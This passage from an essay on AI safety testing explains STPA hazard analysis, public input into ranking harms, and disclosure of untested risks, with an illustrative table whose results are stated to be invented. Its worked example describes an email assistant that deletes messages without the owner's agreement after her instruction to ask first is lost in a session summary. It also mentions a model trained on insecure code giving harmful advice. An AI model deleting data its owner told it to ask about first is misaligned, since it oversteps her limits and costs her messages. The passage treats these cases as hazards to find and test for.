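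1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each action that a controller can take, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, not to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop too soon or continue too long.
4. Work out what could cause each of these dangerous situations.

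Suppose a company gives its email assistant the ability to delete messages. The harm to prevent is the mailbox's owner losing a message she needs. She controls the assistant through her instructions, the assistant controls the mailbox, and she learns what it has done from its reports. Deleting messages is dangerous if she hasn't agreed to it or has told the assistant to stop.

The team then asks why the assistant might delete something without her agreement. Perhaps she told it to ask first, but the session grew so long that the software summarised it and left out her instruction. The team can now state the harm: "after the software summarises a session, the assistant deletes a message without asking, although its owner told it to ask". None of the 40 agent benchmarks tests for this failure, but a team that knows how the software works could find it on paper in an afternoon.

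The diagram can include people and organisations, so the method can also help with systemic harms. If an analyst drew ten firms that use the same hiring tool, she might notice that nobody receives information about all ten, and that a rejected applicant has no way to report a mistake to any of them.

Like other ways of planning ahead, STPA depends on what the analysts know. An outsider who didn't know that the software summarises long sessions would probably miss the deleted messages. It is also hard to see how anyone could have predicted from a diagram of the email assistant that training a model on insecure code makes it give harmful advice about other subjects. The analysis can produce far more scenarios than a team has time to test, and it doesn't estimate their probabilities. It is a good way to turn some otherwise unexpected failures into stated harms, but the team still needs a rule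 for dividing its time and some open-ended testing to find what the analysts missed.

### Who decides how bad a harm is

In the allocation model, *p* and *k* are factual questions, even if nobody knows the answers. *L* is partly a value judgement, because people have to decide whether a teenager's dependence on a chatbot is worse than a leaked bank statement. Testers have no special expertise in making that judgement. Rauh and colleagues similarly argue that even choosing a target requires a judgement about which harms matter, so an evaluation always reflects its designers' values.

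The public currently has little say in these choices. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Participants in these events can help a company find faults, but they join after the company has built the system, so they have no direct influence over its purpose. The researchers ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They still see some value in the events as a way to teach people how AI systems fail.

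*Experimental Publics* makes a related distinction between public feedback used as an evaluation tool and feedback that comes from deliberation. It connects this to a 1920s debate between the American writers Walter Lippmann and John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could judge complicated public questions, while Dewey thought democracy depended on their learning to do so together.

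Some participation of the kind Dewey favoured would be practical. Before testing the tutoring chatbot, the school district could invite 30 pupils, parents and teachers to discuss a list of possible harms and rank them by how bad they would be. The group might decide that losing confidence in maths matters much more than swearing. The testers would then estimate how likely each harm is and how hard it would be to find.

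Letting the public decide everything would be a mistake, though. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential risks much less likely than present harms, so a popular vote on how to spend the 60 days might leave no time for rare catastrophes. Taking part also takes people's time, and Rauh and colleagues note that some communities may not want to be included in testing at all.

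A company that decides alone which harms to test for has a conflict of interest. One person told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". It would be better for the people a product affects to rank how bad its possible harms are, and for independent experts to estimate how likely those harms are. The company would then explain publicly where it departed from their advice. For harms that could affect almost everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, an elected government has a better claim to set the priorities than a company or a workshop of 30 people.

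### Reporting what nobody tested

Some harms will go untested however a team divides its time, and people who rely on the results need to know which, but most published tests come without that information. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit statement of the risks not covered. Li and colleagues examined 45 resources for agent safety, including five that weren't benchmarks of agents' behaviour, and found that 26 lacked basic details such as the number of tasks or tools.

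A general warning that a product may have unknown risks is of little use, because it is true of every product. A useful disclosure lists each harm the team considered and the time spent on it. For any harm the team didn't test, it also includes the reason and what the company believes in the meantime. The phone company's disclosure might look like this (the results are invented).

| Harm | Days | Limits of the testing | What the company believes or will do |
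|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer uses the assistant to collect passcodes | 19 | Covered calls in English only | It worked on 4 of 200 accounts before a fix and on none of 200 afterwards, so the rate could still be as high as 1.5% |
| Failures not on the list | 41 | Time ran out while testers were still finding new kinds | Two new kinds appeared in the last week, so more probably remain |
| Pushing pensioners into unsuitable investments | 0 | No time before release | It would probably work at least sometimes; testing will finish by March |
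| Scam calls in Polish | 0 | No tester speaks Polish | Unknown, so the company has switched Polish off |
| Loss of call-centre jobs | 0 | The company can't measure this alone | It will publish the number of calls by industry for economists to use |

The reasons call for different responses. More money would solve the problem of the pensioners, whereas studying the effect on jobs requires someone with data from the whole industry. The company should also publish its estimates of *p*, *L* and *k*, so critics can dispute a particular number instead of just saying the company tested the wrong things.

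A list of untested harms could help attackers find weaknesses. For a sensitive weakness, the company could give the details to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish only that a gap exists. The list could also be used in court as evidence that the company knew about a harm and didn't test for it, which gives the company a reason to keep the list short. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report honestly. Such protection should cover the disclosure but not the decision to sell a product despite a serious known danger. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for a harm just by listing it.

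Companies could also fill these lists with vague entries. Outsiders can check for this after a year by comparing a company's list of untested harms with the incidents that happened. If most of the serious incidents were on the list, the company foresaw them but spent its time on other tests. If most were missing, it should probably put more of next year's 60 days into open-ended testing.
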